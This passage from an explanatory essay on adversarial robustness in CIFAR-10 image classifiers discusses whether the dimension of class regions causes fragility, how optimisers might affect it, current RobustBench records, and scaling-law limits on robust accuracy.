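Strictly, each of these regions has 3,072 dimensions. A network's confidence changes continuously with the image, so if it is above 90% for one image, it is above 90% for every image close enough to it. The set of images that people recognise as cats also has 3,072 dimensions, because a cat is still recognisable after small changes to every pixel. Natural photographs of cats are therefore only a small part of that set. Including the altered images needn't raise the participation ratio much. If a class varies equally in ten directions, with a variance of 10 in each, adding independent noise of up to 8/255 to every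 pixel raises the ratio only from 10 to 10.2.

A region's volume limits how far it can be from most points in the cube, but its participation ratio does not. By the Gaussian comparison behind the cube theorem of Shafahi and colleagues, any region with a billionth of the cube's volume lies within 3.3 of 99% of all points in the cube, whatever its shape. The measured distances are therefore better evidence about the size of class regions than the dimensions are, although, like all distances found by attacks, they are only upper limits. They show that noise images are close to every class for the ordinary network, but the robust networks might have shorter routes that the sampling did not find.

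### Cause, or another description?

The results for the 18 networks are correlational, because Salvatore and colleagues did not test whether changing the dimension of a network's class regions changes its robustness.

Fragility could also produce the high dimension in a simple way. If a network is fragile on noise, a tiny change makes it confident that a noise image shows a cat. The resulting samples are then almost identical to the starting noise, which varies equally in all directions. The measurements fit this explanation well. A million images of pure noise would have an estimated participation ratio of about 3,063, and the ordinary network's samples had about 3,060. Most of the samples' variances were near 0.1, compared with 0.083 for the starting noise.

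In a robust network, by contrast, the noise has to change a great deal before the network becomes confident. If these large changes follow a few shared patterns, the participation ratio falls. The dimension may then be another measure of how easily noise fools the network, rather than the reason small changes to photographs fool it. The climb also stops as soon as confidence passes 90%, so the samples come from the edge of the region and may not represent its interior.

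The confidence threshold is a further difficulty, because robust networks typically give only 60% to 70% confidence to CIFAR-10 test images that they classify correctly, while ordinary ones often give 95% or more. So an ordinary network's 90% region contains many of the photographs it recognises, while a robust network's excludes typical ones. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by the same positive constant would change the 90% region without changing any label or robustness radius. Repeating the measurements at several thresholds would show how much the results depend on the threshold.

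A classifier can be robust on the data even in high dimension. Suppose one class contains only an all-black picture, the other contains only an all-white one, and the classifier separates them by average brightness. An l-infinity attacker has to change every value by 0.5 to reach the boundary, and no classifier can guarantee more for both classes. Yet each class takes up half of the cube, with a participation ratio of almost 3,072 if the classifier is confident close to its boundary. The two pictures are as far from that boundary as possible, although noise images are right beside it.

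Salvatore and colleagues argue that networks can't be robust until their class regions have as few dimensions as human concepts. The brightness example shows that this isn't true in general, but it may still hold for photographs in ten classes, where the boundaries have to separate far more varied images. The network with 43.21% robust accuracy suggests that a network can be moderately robust even when its class regions have more than a thousand dimensions.

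### A geometry that training produces

Despite these doubts about cause and effect, the study adds to the earlier geometric results by measuring perceptual manifolds, which depend on the trained network. The localisation that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured depends only on the images. All 18 networks classify the same CIFAR-10 test images, yet the average dimension of their class regions ranges from about 250 to 3,060, so the geometry of those images cannot explain the difference between the networks.

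Training can explain this, since photographs constrain a classifier only near the photographs themselves. However, the networks differed in architecture as well as training objective, and many of the robust ones were trained on extra images.

Salvatore and colleagues took trained networks from the leaderboard and did not vary the optimiser. They used Adam only to help with sampling. An earlier study, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022), provides a little evidence about the effect of the random starting weights. It estimated the dimension of a class's region by searching for the class within random flat slices of image space. A slice with few dimensions usually misses a thin region, just as two random lines in a room usually miss each other, so the number of dimensions a slice needs to meet the region indicates how many the region lacks. Two ResNets trained from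 different random weights gave similar results.

One could test whether the optimiser matters by training the same architecture on the same images with SGD, Adam and Muon, from several random starts, and comparing networks with equal ordinary accuracy. The attacks would have to be weak, such as the changes of 2/255 at which Ma and colleagues still found a clear difference between SGD and Adam. If SGD's advantage in robustness came with lower-dimensional class regions, the optimiser would be affecting the geometry far from the data as well as near it.

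That experiment would still not show that dimension causes fragility. Testing this would require lowering the dimension directly, for instance by training a network to be unsure about noise images, and then attacking the network on photographs. If the dimension fell but robust accuracy did not rise, high dimension would accompany fragility without causing it.

### 73.71% on small photographs

Even the best training methods are far from solving the problem. On 2 April 2026, the highest robust accuracy RobustBench listed for CIFAR-10 was 73.71%, for l-infinity changes of up to 8/255. The network with that score classified 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. On CIFAR-100, the highest robust accuracy listed was 42.66%.

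Progress appears to have slowed. The leaderboard's 2018 entry for Madry and colleagues has 44.04% on CIFAR-10, and the record dates from 2024. When Bunzel (2026) examined the leaderboard for *VanillaBench*, all 98 of its robust CIFAR-10 networks for this attack dated from 2018 to 2024. Bunzel gives the top score as 75.28%, which is the AutoAttack result of a network that does not hold the record. An attack adapted to this second network's defence reduced its accuracy to 73.10%, which puts it in second place.

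Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues set the record in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They trained their best network adversarially, using SGD with momentum, on 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times as many as in CIFAR-10's training set. The training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

They also asked what further scaling would achieve. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted a formula for the adversarial loss on test images:

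loss = A/N^α + B/M^β + E.

N is the number of weights, M is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. More weights shrink the first term and more images shrink the second, but neither affects E. Better synthetic images reduce both B and E. The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with unlimited, perfect synthetic images.

Part of this ceiling comes from the test itself. In a small study with human participants, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people also score about 90% on the attacked images, because about a tenth of the images no longer fit their original labels. A network that agreed with people about those images would be marked wrong. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, up to a billion times as many as their record took. From this long extrapolation, they conclude that closing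 the gap will take better algorithms and architectures as well as more computation.

They used SGD with momentum throughout, so their formula describes how robustness scales under that type of optimiser. Nobody has established whether another optimiser would change the ceiling on robustness or only the compute needed to approach it.
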